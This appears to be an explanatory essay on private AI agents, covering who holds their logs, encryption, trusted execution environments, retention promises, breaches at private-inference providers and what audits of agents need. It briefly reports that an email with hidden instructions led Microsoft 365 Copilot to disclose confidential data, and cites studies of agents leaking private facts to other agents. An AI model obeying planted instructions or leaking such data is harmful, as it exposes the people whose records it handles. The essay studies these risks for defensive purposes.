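# Private AI agents and the need to audit what they do

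## AI agents, their records and the parties who hold them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, sending messages or spending money, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. An agent told to restock a medicine cupboard will look up what is missing, compare prices, write to a supplier and pay. It needs access to private files to do this, and it leaves records of theTask that include copies of the files it read, the messages it sent and the reasoning the model generated before each step. These records are the main evidence when something goes wrong, but they also contain a second copy of the private files. Engineers, companies and lawmakers disagree about who should be able to read the records.

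Definitions of an AI agent differ mostly in where they set the threshold. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which deals with security incidents, adopts the European Union's definition, which centers on systems that pursue goals rather than isolated tasks, with little human direction. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses specific criteria for its survey of 30 prominent products. A product qualified if it could make consequential decisions without constant input, make at least three tool calls on its own to carry out a broad instruction, change things in its surroundings, and handle vague requests across different kinds of work.

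Because an agent can act as well as produce text, its mistake can lead to the wrong goods being shipped, not just a wrong answer on a screen. The mistake is also harder to trace because an agent works in many steps. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an incident with an ordinary AI system may involve only one input and one output, whereas an agent's incident unfolds over a sequence of reasoning, tool calls and memory lookups, and the cause may occur many steps before the harm.

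### One order, layer by layer

In a hypothetical clinic, a nurse asks the clinic's agent to reorder a drug for the patients who will need it next week. The agent reads the patient files, asks a supplier's agent for a quote and places the order. The tablets that arrive are 10 mg, but the files call for 5 mg. When the clinic's manager rings to complain, the supplier's clerk mentions one of the patients by name, which the supplier had no reason to know.

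The nurse is the agent's user. The clinic is its deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work and gives it access to data and tools. The agent software, which engineers also call scaffolding or a harness, is ordinary program code that sits between the clinic and the model. The provider is the company that runs the model.

The model only receives and returns text, and some of what it returns is a request to use a tool. The agent software carries out the request, for example by opening a file, then adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which may return another request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a default of sending the full history with every request to the model. With a feature still in beta, Anthropic holds the conversation itself and deletes it within an hour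 of its last use. By the time the model writes the order, the provider has probably received the patient files several times, unless the clinic's software removed them.

Tools receive far less information. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that 20 of the 30 products in Staufer and colleagues' index support. MCP is designed to keep the full history with the agent software and give each tool only the context it needs. The clinic's patient-file system therefore records which files the agent opened but has no information about the order that followed.

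The clinic's agent deals with the supplier's agent through a different standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, the supplier publishes an "agent card" with a structured description of what its agent can do and how to reach it. The clinic's agent reads the card and hands over the task without needing a human to broker the exchange. The agents remain opaque to each other. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* lists this as a privacy benefit, since neither side has to reveal its agent's memory, logic or tools. But it also makes later investigation harder. If the supplier's agent picked the wrong line from its own catalogue, the clinic cannot see that, because A2A, by the foundation's account, leaves out a vendor agent's internal calls.

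No single party in this chain can see all of it. Nearly all the products in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the company that sells the agent software often does not provide the model. Staufer and colleagues describe the agents that businesses assemble on such platforms as joint products, because the company running the platform cannot anticipate every use and the business deploying the agent cannot inspect the underlying model.

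### How a name gets out

A leak like the clinic's can happen without an attacker. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,410 conversations between pairs of agents. Each agent held a fictitious person's profile, with an average of 147 personal facts, and one agent in each pair had an errand, such as negotiating with a landlord. Labels marked which facts suited the errand. In six-turn conversations, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, disclosed 0.8 percent of the facts it should have withheld. If most of a profile is off limits, that is roughly one fact per conversation. The same model shared only about a quarter of the facts the errand required. Models that shared more of the required facts also leaked more, and leakage as much as tripled between one turn and six. All seven models tested were open-weight, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the percentages may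 not apply to the strongest commercial models.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) report in *AgentLeak* that a scheduling agent in a healthcare system returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. The nurse would not have noticed. To measure how common such leaks are, they examined 4,979 runs with models from the GPT-4o generation. Private data leaked into the final output in 27.2 percent of runs, and into the output, the messages between agents or their shared memory in 68.9 percent. By subtraction, someone who checked only the final answer would have missed the leak in about 42 of every 100 runs. The researchers used a strict standard, counting any private field beyond the minimum for the task as a leak, even between two agents of the same organisation. This hardly matters for the clinic's case, because its message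 went to another company.

### Who holds which records

The fullest record of an agent's work is the activity log described in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). It contains every input and output of every component: the instructions, the web pages and files the agent read, the model's reasoning, the actions it took, and the time of each.

Whether the clinic has such a log depends on settings its manager has quite possibly never seen. The AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, records inputs and outputs unless the developer turns this off. By contrast, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a draft standard for logging agents, makes recording messages opt-in. It requires only the names of the operation and the provider, and recommends a count of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Two clinics with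 identical agents could therefore have very different evidence. Finished products also vary. Staufer and colleagues found detailed traces of actions in 10 of the 30 products they examined, and summaries of the model's reasoning without detailed tool traces in another 6.

The provider usually keeps its copy only briefly. OpenAI by default keeps logs that may contain prompts and answers for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or it is needed to prevent harm. For customers whose own software calls its models, as the clinic's agent software would, Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* If its automated classifiers flag inputs or outputs as violations, it keeps them for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. In its ready-made business products, such as Claude for Work, Anthropic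 keeps saved chats until the customer deletes them. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. If the box of tablets sits unopened for six weeks, the provider most likely no longer has a copy, with or without such an agreement.

| Party | Records it would ordinarily hold | On the wrong strength | On the patient's name |
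|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse (user) | Her instruction and the final confirmation | Whether she specified a strength | Usually nothing |
| Clinic (deployer) | The agent software's log, with content if the settings allow it; the order and invoice | The step at which 5 mg became 10 mg, if that happened on the clinic's side | The message with the name in it, and the steps that led up to it |
| Provider | Prompts and answers, commonly for up to 30 days | Much the same as the clinic's log | Much the same as the clinic's log |
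| Patient-file system (tool) | Which files the agent opened, and when | The strength in the file | That the agent opened this patient's file |
| Supplier | Messages in both directions, its own agent's log, packing records | The strength in the quote, in the order and in the box | The name as it arrived, and whether the supplier's agent had asked for it |

Where the agent software runs on its maker's own servers, that company may hold the clinic's log too.

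No single row is enough to explain the error in the tablet order. If the order message has 5 mg in it, the supplier made the mistake, and the clinic needs only that message and some way to prove that it is the one the supplier received. If the message has 10 mg in it, the number changed somewhere during the agent's run or in the supplier's quote, and someone has to go back through the log to find where. Comparing logs from different companies is difficult, partly because the clocks of separate systems disagree, as Pustozerova and colleagues warn. Shared identifiers help, and the field names that the Model Context Protocol (2026) standardized in July let software follow one tool call from the agent through the tool and on to whatever the tool calls next.

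### Content, metadata and encryption

Content is the text of prompts, answers, messages and tool calls. Metadata is everything else about an exchange, such as who took part, when, and how much they sent. OpenTelemetry's defaults follow this distinction almost exactly. A metadata-only log might show that the clinic's agent sent the supplier 900 tokens at 10:42. That is a lot for a one-line order, so a manager might suspect that the message included something else, but the name appears only in the content.

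Metadata can still reveal a lot. Regular orders to a firm that makes a single HIV drug reveal something about a clinic's patients, whatever the messages contain. The line between metadata and content is also sometimes unclear. OpenAI counts the outputs of its classifiers, which are automated judgments about a prompt or an answer, as metadata derived from customer content, though each output is a very short summary of that content.

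Encryption turns readable text, called plaintext, into ciphertext that only the holder of the right key can turn back into plaintext. The threats it protects against depend on where the keys are kept.

Encryption in transit protects data from anyone who intercepts it between two machines. The receiving machine decrypts the data, so the recipient can read all of it. When the clinic's agent software sends a request to OpenAI, for example, OpenAI decrypts it. Encryption at rest protects data on a disk from someone who steals the disk, but not from the company that holds the key.

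In end-to-end encryption, only the communicating endpoints hold the keys, so no carrier between them can read the content. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel et al., 2023), a draft for the internet's standards body, calls for confidentiality (outsiders cannot read a message), integrity (nobody can alter it unnoticed) and authenticity (each end can tell who the other is).

Agents fit badly into end-to-end encryption, because a model works on plaintext. *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* (Knodel and Fábrega, 2025) concludes that adding AI to an encrypted service reopens the question of what an "end" is and where it is. When two people message each other, the ends are their phones. But if the clinic's agent drafts a message to the supplier using a model on the provider's servers, those servers handle the plaintext before the message is encrypted. Engineers try to address this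 with trusted execution environments, areas of a chip whose data the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Knodel and Fábrega consider these an improvement that falls short of the end-to-end standard.

### Hashes and signatures

Two other tools from cryptography hide nothing by themselves in the way encryption does, but make tampering visible.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always yields the same hash, but changing a dose in it from 5 mg to 10 mg yields a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash or to work back from the hash to the file. If the clinic gives an outsider a hash of its log on Monday, it can't secretly edit the log on Friday, even though the outsider hasn't read any of it. Short texts can still be guessed. Someone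 who knows that the drug comes in four strengths can hash all four possible orders and see which one matches, so designers mix in a secret random value before hashing. If the clinic deletes its log, nobody can recover it from the hash.

A digital signature ties a text to a signer. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. With the clinic's signature on the order, the supplier cannot swap one strength for another, and the clinic cannot disown what it sent. If the order is mistaken, a valid signature proves only that the clinic's system sent it. In Staufer and colleagues' index, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests, which let websites verify where they came from.

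### Sealed or readable

The argument for sealing the records starts with the privacy of the people in them. The clinic's patients chose neither the agent nor the provider, and the log collects extracts from their files that no clerk would have copied into one place. Every company with a readable copy adds staff who might look at it, a system that thieves might break into, and another party that a court could order to hand it over. Replacing names with codes gives less protection than it appears to; *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points to research on attacks that recover sensitive information from data treated this way. The problem also grows as the agent becomes more useful. Rob Leathern, in a 2025 newsletter essay, calls this the "verification paradox" because a more powerful agent needs closer monitoring, and closely monitoring an agent that handles someone's email, bank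 account and health records means closely monitoring that person. So outsiders should hold no content they can read and as little other data as possible.

Investigators need readable records to explain how an agent leaked confidential data and to prevent it from happening again. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's 365 Copilot disclose such data. Ezell and colleagues, working from public information, could list possible causes but could not tell which were responsible without the logs and the model's reasoning. According to *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), detailed logs also let investigators connect an agent's behaviour to a particular user's choices, but more detail raises more serious privacy concerns. Deliberate misuse can be harder to spot than an accident. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises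 not to retain eligible customers' prompts and answers, but acknowledges that some serious risks may become visible only across several interactions.

Neither argument settles anything until someone specifies who must not see what, and who must be able to check what. The clinic could hide its patient files from the provider's staff and still trace the tablets, provided its own log records their strength at every step. It cannot hide the message from the supplier, who already has it. The patient is in a harder position. If she doubts the clinic's account of what its agent sent, she needs proof from a log she has no right to read, because it contains other people's files.

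## What it means for an agent to run privately

Companies that sell AI services use "private" for at least five different arrangements. The easiest way to tell them apart is to ask who could still read the content and what a customer has to trust for that answer to be true. The table answers both questions for the clinic's agent, which sends patient files to a model with every request.

| Guarantee | Who could still read the patient files | What the clinic has to trust |
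|---|---|---|
| Retention promise (ZDR) | The provider's systems, and anyone who breaks into them, while the model works | The provider's conduct and settings, and those of any company it passes requests to |
| End-to-end encrypted transport | Both ends, including the provider's server if the model runs there | The software and keys at each end |
| On-device processing | Whoever controls the device | The device and the agent software on it |
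| Private inference in a TEE | Only the code inside the protected machine | The chip maker, the published code, the people who check it and the guards at the data centre |
| Computing on encrypted data | Only the holder of the key | The mathematics, and the client software that holds the key |

The supplier appears in none of the rows, because no way of running the model hides a message from the company that receives it.

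### Promises to delete

Zero data retention does not change how a model runs, and the provider's servers still decrypt every prompt. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a community news report, qualifies the promise by stating that the provider does not "routinely" store prompts and responses. This wording allows exceptions, such as a legal order.

Deleting the copy quickly still helps, because a thief who breaks in on Friday finds nothing from Monday. But the promise to delete it depends on the company that made the promise. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, points out that such a promise cannot prevent an acquisition, a change in terms or a breach. De Poorter runs Belfort, which sells an alternative, so the argument is also a sales pitch, but events in the same month supported it.

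*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test of such promises by the security company Dragos. Over several months, the researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a set of fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read. They found breaches at three providers, stolen prompts, and providers that had ignored ZDR settings.

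OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests on to many providers, then dropped three of them. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) adds that the company withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's entry point for one model. It did so in some cases only as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of broken promises. This kind of test also cannot prove that a provider keeps no data. Planted keys reveal only whether someone tries to use them, so a provider that stores every prompt but never looks at what it has stored would pass.

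### Encrypted transport and local models

Encrypting the connection to the model prevents network companies from reading the traffic. But the provider, the party most customers worry about, can still read everything because its server decrypts the traffic.

Moving the model onto the clinic's own computer removes that party. *AI Assistants* (de Alfaro, Fábrega and colleagues) describes this as the most natural solution and as fully compatible with end-to-end encryption, since the data never leaves the device. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) also call AI features that run entirely on a device "less concerning" in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. But consumer devices can run only lightweight models, which are less capable, so companies send the harder requests to a server.

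An agent can also send data elsewhere even when its model runs locally. The clinic's agent still has to contact the supplier and pay, and every message and tool call sends some content out.

### Remote attestation, step by step

Private inference in a TEE keeps the large model on a server and tries to lock out the server's owner. The clinic cannot walk into a distant data centre and inspect the machine. Instead it relies on remote attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which code is running. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how providers combine this with public logs, using chips from makers such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Details vary, but the procedure goes roughly like this:

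1. The provider publishes the source code of the software that will handle prompts, and a hash of the finished program as its fingerprint. If outsiders can rebuild exactly the same program from the source, they can confirm that the fingerprint belongs to it.
2. When the protected machine starts, the hardware hashes the software as it loads. Engineers call the result a measurement.
3. Software inside the machine generates a new pair of keys. The private key never leaves.
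4. The chip signs a statement that contains the measurement, a hash of the machine's public key and a random number chosen by the client. The chip's signing key traces back to its manufacturer.
5. The clinic's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with the published fingerprint, and looks for its own random number, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
6. Only then does it use the machine's public key to set up a session key, and encrypt the prompt with that.
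7. A public log keeps the certificates and the changes to the code, so that an auditor can check months later what ran on a given day.

In symbols, the signed statement is Sign(H(code) ‖ H(pk) ‖ n), where H is a hash function, pk is the machine's public key, n is the client's random number, and ‖ means that the pieces are joined end to end. Without H(pk), a dishonest provider could use one protected machine to produce genuine certificates and have a second, unprotected machine receive the prompts.

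The comparison in step 5 shows only that two programs are identical. A person has to read the source to find out whether that program copies prompts to a disk. If someone competent has read it and found no such function, attestation lets a customer check a retention promise. According to Miller, a main purpose of the technology for Phala, a company that sells private inference, is to let it offer evidence, before anyone asks, that it has kept to its ZDR policy.

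### Three products, and what leaves the machine

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) found only one publicly announced system in which a server could process content from encrypted messages for an AI assistant, Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Apple introduced it that year to handle requests too heavy for an iPhone or a Mac. The device encrypts each request so that only servers whose measured software appears in a public log can read it. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address, and the server deletes the data after answering. Apple designed the original servers around its own chips, but in 2026 it extended the system to Google hardware, so users have to trust Google as well as Apple.

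Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing for WhatsApp, which uses TEEs on Meta's servers to run optional features such as summaries of unread messages. It uses the same main elements as Apple's system, including the outside relay and a public record of approved software.

OpenAI's Private Inference is newer and much smaller than Apple's and Meta's products. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that the company began testing it with a small group of business customers on November 25, 2026. It is an alpha version with no date for general release. Prompts and answers stay encrypted outside attested hardware, and in theory OpenAI's engineers cannot read them during a run. Private Inference matters more for agents than the other two products because a business could connect its own tools to a frontier model, whereas Apple and Meta mostly offer fixed features.

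Apple, Meta and OpenAI still need to know when a server crashes or slows down. Engineers normally learn this from logs, which often contain parts of the request that caused the problem. Apple left general-purpose logging and remote staff login out of Private Cloud Compute. Only log entries and metrics in formats that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a server. Meta lets a limited set of reliability logs leave its protected machines. OpenAI pairs Private Inference with Private Safety Processing, an automated scan for misuse that does not store customer data, so a judgment about a request may leave the system even when none of the request's text does.

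Diagnostics of this kind are close to useless for the clinic's manager. They might show that a server failed at 10:42, but they would not show that a dose changed from 5 mg to 10 mg, and the designers would count it as a leak if they did.

### How private inference has failed

Miller traces the problems in late 2026 at Phala, NEAR AI and Venice, which all sell private inference, to causes that had little in common.

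Phala was apparently one of the three providers that OpenRouter dropped. The breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the TEE was not protecting it. The attacker still had to get past Phala's outer defences, and did so through its monitoring dashboard, a diagnostic tool outside the protected hardware. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported similar problems before. The incident counts against the way Phala ran its service, but not against the chips, whose protection was not in use. It also counts against the checking, because a client that insists on a valid certificate for every connection should have refused to send that server a prompt.

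NEAR AI's TEE worked as intended, but SGLang, the open-source model-serving program running inside it, had a vulnerability. NEAR AI had never set a password on SGLang's administrative functions, and a bug in the company's own proxy let an outsider reach one of them. Between November 6 and 8, an attacker ran malicious code inside the TEE. Attestation offers little help against this kind of attack because it can prove that a machine started with the approved software, but not that the software is secure.

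A company called teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every version of the software since July. In August its reviewers flagged the missing password, and in September they noted that only the proxy protected the administrative functions from outside access. By teemoon's own account, its audits "recorded the open door and missed both" of the steps that the attacker used. The problem they did record evidently went unfixed. Publishing code lets outsiders find faults in it, but the company still has to read their reports.

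Venice resells private inference and forwards its customers' encrypted prompts to machines it does not run. A security researcher known as KTibow reported a flaw in how the answers were returned. The key for encrypting each answer travelled outside the encryption, and Venice's server rewrote it on every request. An insider, or someone who had broken into Venice, could therefore have substituted another key and read the answers. Because the flaw was in the protocol, this could have happened even if the chips worked perfectly. It resembles the missing H(pk) described above, except that here the key that needed protection was the customer's, not the machine's. Four volunteer reviews of this code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the flaw.

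There was generally little checking at these companies. Miller knows of no professional audit of the software except a 2025 audit of dstack, a component that all three services share. He also knows of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covers it. Apple, which has more money, offers up to $1 million for the most serious attacks on Private Cloud Compute.

In 2025, several research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server and inexpensive equipment could defeat the protections of widely used Intel and AMD chips. In some cases, they recovered the secret keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can forge an attestation for a machine that has no protection, and reading the source code will not reveal the forgery.

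Intel and AMD replied that their designs do not aim to stop physical attacks. That is a fair description of the product, but it is a problem for the customer, because the machine's owner or the cloud company that houses it has the easiest physical access. The clinic can verify the code remotely, but it has to trust what others tell it about the locks and cameras at the data centre.

### Computing on data that stays encrypted

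Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) avoids these hardware problems because the server never has any plaintext. As de Alfaro and colleagues explain, a server can add two encrypted numbers without decrypting them and get an encryption of their sum. For example, a server that holds Enc(5) and Enc(10) can compute Enc(15) without learning any of the three numbers. A language model is mostly a long series of multiplications and additions, with some functions in between that are harder to compute under encryption. A server can therefore, in principle, run a whole model this way and return an answer that only the customer can decrypt.

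Cost has always been the main problem with homomorphic encryption. An older estimate in *Homomorphic Encryption and LLM*, by Zama, a company that develops the technique, put the price at about $5,000 per token on ordinary processors. Zama reckoned that the method would make economic sense only at one cent per token or less, which meant a 500,000-fold improvement.

Much of that gap has closed. On November 30, 2026, Belfort released Bel-0, a research preview that runs Llama 3.1 8B on encrypted data with eight NVIDIA B200 graphics processors. De Poorter reports that it starts answering within five seconds and is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. *Current limitations*, Belfort's companion page, gives the speed as 1.7 tokens per second. The company estimates that a dollar would buy 2,800 tokens if several users could share one processor. That is under a twentieth of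 a cent per token, far below Zama's threshold, but still about $360 per million tokens. Commercial hosts typically charge well under a dollar per million to run the same small model on plaintext. The preview serves only one user at a time, so nobody can buy at the estimated price yet.

Bel-0 is not close to running an agent. It limits prompts to 128 tokens, and prompt and answer together to 513, so the 900-token message to the supplier would not fit. A full-length prompt leaves room for a 385-token answer, which takes nearly four minutes to generate. The system also keeps no history between requests, though an agent's model needs that history at every step. Its model is also the one that did poorly on errands in the tests by Sharma and colleagues.

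All users of the preview share one secret key, so Belfort tells them to send only test data. Sharing a key is a convenience for the demonstration, as each separate key would require about 45 GB of additional key material on the server. Even in a finished product, each request would reveal its arrival time, network address and size to the server. The server could also run a different model from the one the customer asked for and return a validly encrypted answer. Belfort notes that conventional AI services don't give clients proof of correct computation either. But a TEE with working attestation does give some evidence of which program ran, so the method in the table that protects content most strongly provides weaker evidence about the code than a TEE does.

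Encryption can also protect data on its way between agents, at a far lower cost. Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCrypt*, start from the assumption that an agent will sooner or later send something to the wrong recipient. They therefore take the decision about who can read a piece of data away from the agent. Their system has three levels:

- At Level 1, agents exchange plaintext, which suits only public information.
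- At Level 2, the tool that fetches data from a database encrypts each item before the agent receives it, under a key that only people with the right role hold.
- At Level 3, an agent may compute with private data, and a separate program encrypts the result so that only someone entitled to see every input can open it.

The J.P. Morgan researchers illustrate Level 2 with a mix-up of names. An agent has to send Aron's salary to his manager, Alice, but fetches Aaron's by mistake. Alice receives ciphertext that she cannot decrypt. The rule at Level 3 prevents a subtler leak. Suppose Alice is allowed to see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks for her own salary if Charlie earns over $100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to see either number, but she learns something about Charlie's salary from which one she receives. Because the result depends on Charlie's salary,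 the system locks it with his permissions too.

In 914 test scenarios, which included impersonation and hidden instructions, the agents reasoned correctly at least 84 percent of the time, and privacy held in every scenario. The perfect privacy result comes mostly from the system's design. If the labels are right and the keys are safe, a confused agent that sends data to the wrong person sends it in a form that person cannot read. The guarantee covers only labelled data, so somebody has to decide in advance who may see each field. If the clinic's patient-file system had encrypted names for clinic staff only, the supplier's clerk would not have learned any patient's name. A name typed into a free-text note would be harder to catch.

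Who runs the model also matters again at Level 3. In its standard form, the agent computes on plaintext, so a provider that runs its model receives that plaintext. Where this is unacceptable, Karthikeyan and colleagues offer homomorphic encryption as an option for calculations such as sums and percentiles, which are much simpler than a language model.

### Whether a protected server counts as an end

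Some companies, including Venice, describe AI processing in a TEE as end-to-end encrypted. Knodel and colleagues object because the term originally carried a strict promise that an outsider could not learn even a message's first letter or whether it contained a certain word. They accept processing away from the user's device only if no third party can see or use the content without breaking encryption, and the system uses it only to fulfil that user's own requests.

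Six of the same researchers argue in *AI Assistants* that TEEs cannot replace end-to-end encryption in a messaging service. End-to-end encryption depends on mathematical assumptions and sound software, while the security of a TEE depends on the design and manufacture of a chip, a younger field in which researchers keep discovering new weaknesses. De Alfaro and colleagues therefore consider the two guarantees incomparable. Portnoy and Klosowski likewise hold that secure messaging and AI remain in conflict. The 2025 attacks directly confirm the worry about chips.

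Companies that build private inference, such as Phala, make a different comparison. As Miller describes their case, the alternative to a TEE is a provider that reads everything and promises to forget it. A TEE replaces that promise with open code and a certificate that outsiders can match against the code, so customers no longer have to trust the provider. The critics concede that TEEs are a significant improvement over plaintext processing and can already run large, state-of-the-art models, which homomorphic encryption cannot. Builders could add that messaging apps were never quite as strict as the definition, since Knodel and colleagues themselves observe that link previews, which some encrypted apps show by default, would violate it.

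Most of the dispute is resolved by specifying who can read the data before a TEE is introduced. The clinic already sends plaintext to a provider, so a TEE reduces the number of people who can read it. Two friends on WhatsApp start with a conversation that Meta cannot read. Summarizing it on Meta's servers exposes it to a machine whose security depends on the work of many people, and one friend can send the other's messages there by choosing to use the feature. So the critics are right about the name, and the builders are right that a business choosing between a TEE and a retention promise should prefer the TEE. The name also matters legally, since US agencies have sued companies that advertised end-to-end encryption when some of the data lacked it.

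### Auditing the code and auditing the conduct

People who sell private inference often call it auditable. An auditor can indeed take the certificates from a public log, match them to published source code, and establish which program handled prompts on a given day. This checks the system's code, but the clinic's manager needs to know what the agent did: which files it opened, what it wrote to the supplier, and at which step 5 mg became 10 mg.

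Attestation only allows an auditor to check the code. The same program, with the same measurement, can place a correct order or a wrong one, because the order also depends on the patient files, the supplier's quote and some randomness in how models choose words. Even if the measurement covers both the model and the software around it, the auditor learns which model wrote the order but not what the order contained. The certificate would look the same whether or not the machine sent a patient's name to the supplier.

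Attestation also covers only part of the agent. In the clinic's case, the attested machine would run the model, while the agent software runs on the clinic's computers and the tools run elsewhere. Engineers could place a monitoring program inside the protected machine and attest that too, but its findings would still have to be sent outside the machine in some form, and someone would have to decide how much they may reveal.

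A provider that honours a ZDR agreement, runs the model in a secure TEE, or computes only on encrypted data has no readable record of the agent's run to give an investigator. The only full account of what the agent did may then be the log kept by the clinic, which the patient wants to check.

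## What an audit of an agent needs to know

Whether the clinic's log is good enough depends on what someone wants to check with it. People use "audit" for at least five jobs, which need very different evidence: stopping an agent's action before it takes effect, detecting misuse spread over many sessions, reconstructing an incident, checking that someone followed a rule, and measuring how people use agents overall. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses one term, monitorability, for much of this. It means how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

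| Purpose | Readable content | Identity | Proof of integrity | Long retention | Human reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping an action in progress | Usually, but only for a moment | Which agent to stop and who can approve the action | Rarely | No | Only to review a block |
| Detecting misuse across sessions | Often, though summaries may do | Yes, to link the sessions | Little, if the provider searches its own records | Weeks to months | To confirm a suspicion |
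| Reconstructing an incident | Yes, in detail | Yes | Yes, if the parties disagree | Until the harm comes to light, and then until the inquiry ends | Yes |
| Checking compliance | Depends on the rule | Yes, of whoever must obey the rule | Yes | As long as anyone may ask | For vague rules |
| Measuring use in aggregate | Categories or counts | Only to avoid counting someone twice | Some | Of the totals only | Rarely |

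An audit can identify an account by a code instead of a name. If the code stays the same across sessions, it is enough to show that forty unusual requests came from one account, though the police would eventually want to know whose account it was.

Proof of integrity matters most when the keeper of a record has a reason to change it. A provider searching its own logs for misuse has little reason to doubt them, but a patient checking a clinic's logs has more. She also needs to know that the log is complete, meaning that it contains everything it was supposed to record. A hash can expose a later edit, but not a message that was never recorded.

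### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* describes three ways to get this evidence. The lightest is an agent identifier, a mark on an agent's output that shows an agent was involved and possibly which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a request to a website. Designers have to choose which outputs carry the mark, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent.

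An identifier can also link to a record of the underlying model's test results, the tools the agent may use, and the people responsible for the agent. A regulator who hears of a financial scam could match the identifier on the payments to this record and ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent down. The identifier itself contains none of the agent's messages, but the record may reveal more, since one suggested entry is the goal the user gave the agent.

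With real-time monitoring, software checks what an agent is doing while it does it, and flags or blocks anything that breaks a rule. This does not require anyone to store a log. A chat service can delete an abusive message the moment it trips a filter without keeping the conversation, and by 2024 some cloud companies were already selling language models with live abuse monitoring and no logging. (At Google, "no logging" meant keeping logs for 72 hours.)

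The drawback is that the software has to decide on the spot, so it works best for clear rules, such as spending caps and bans on using certain tools or leaking sensitive data. It can also compare agents with each other, because prices that move together may indicate collusion even if each agent's behaviour looks normal. The software could pause an agent before a large payment until the user confirms it, much as a bank holds a suspicious transfer.

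Activity logs help people find problems that nobody caught in time. They range from occasional samples to a record of every action, and some harms can be detected only with very long logs. If an agent is slightly biased when it hires staff for a company, the pattern may emerge only after years, or only when someone compares many companies. The log may have to be kept after the agent is gone, because a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory. Agents are easy to log, though. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that designers can have an agent record its own activities automatically, which nobody can do with a human employee.

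Different readers can have different levels of access to a detailed log. *Visibility into AI Agents* grades access by detail, from totals to records without names to records with names, and by number of records, from the whole collection down to single records that a reader must give a compelling reason to see. Someone measuring use needs only totals, and adding a little random noise to them can keep anyone from working out one person's contribution. An incident investigator may need full records with names, but perhaps only for a single run.

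Researchers can sometimes measure use without touching users' logs. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) mentions researchers who protected privacy by giving agents test tasks. AISI studied which tasks agents perform using evidence from 177,000 agent tools.

### What investigators ask for

Reconstruction makes the heaviest demands. Ezell and colleagues adapt methods from aviation and other dangerous industries, which treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. For agents they distinguish three kinds of cause:

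- System factors lie in how developers built the agent, such as its training data, its standing instructions or a bug in the agent software.
- Contextual factors lie in the situation, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, for example overlooking a file or misreading it. The term implies nothing about a human-like mind.

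They then list 18 kinds of information and match them to these causes. Seven belong to the activity log described earlier. Four concern the system: its documentation and history of changes, its code and other components, its exact settings during the run, and access to the model itself so that investigators can run it again. The settings include the model version and the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. The last seven concern the tools, including their versions, their errors, how the agent gained access to them, and their state at the time. If the supplier's catalogue had no 5 mg tablets that morning, that might explain the clinic's order, but the clinic's own log might not show it.

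Only five of the 18 items help with all three kinds of cause. Two of them, the model's reasoning and its answers and actions, are as private as anything in the log. An investigator could have the other three (metadata, the system's settings, and access to the model) without seeing any patient files. Those three would help with a rerun, but a rerun also needs the original inputs.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs for a limited period by default and extend that period when an investigation begins. They suggest longer periods for agents in riskier work, such as those that can spend a user's money. Published incident reports would contain redacted logs, and investigators could ask for the rest. They concede that a full investigation may be impossible when a customer has zero data retention. They propose being strict about who qualifies for it, which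 might reduce misuse but would not help investigators explain an accident.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

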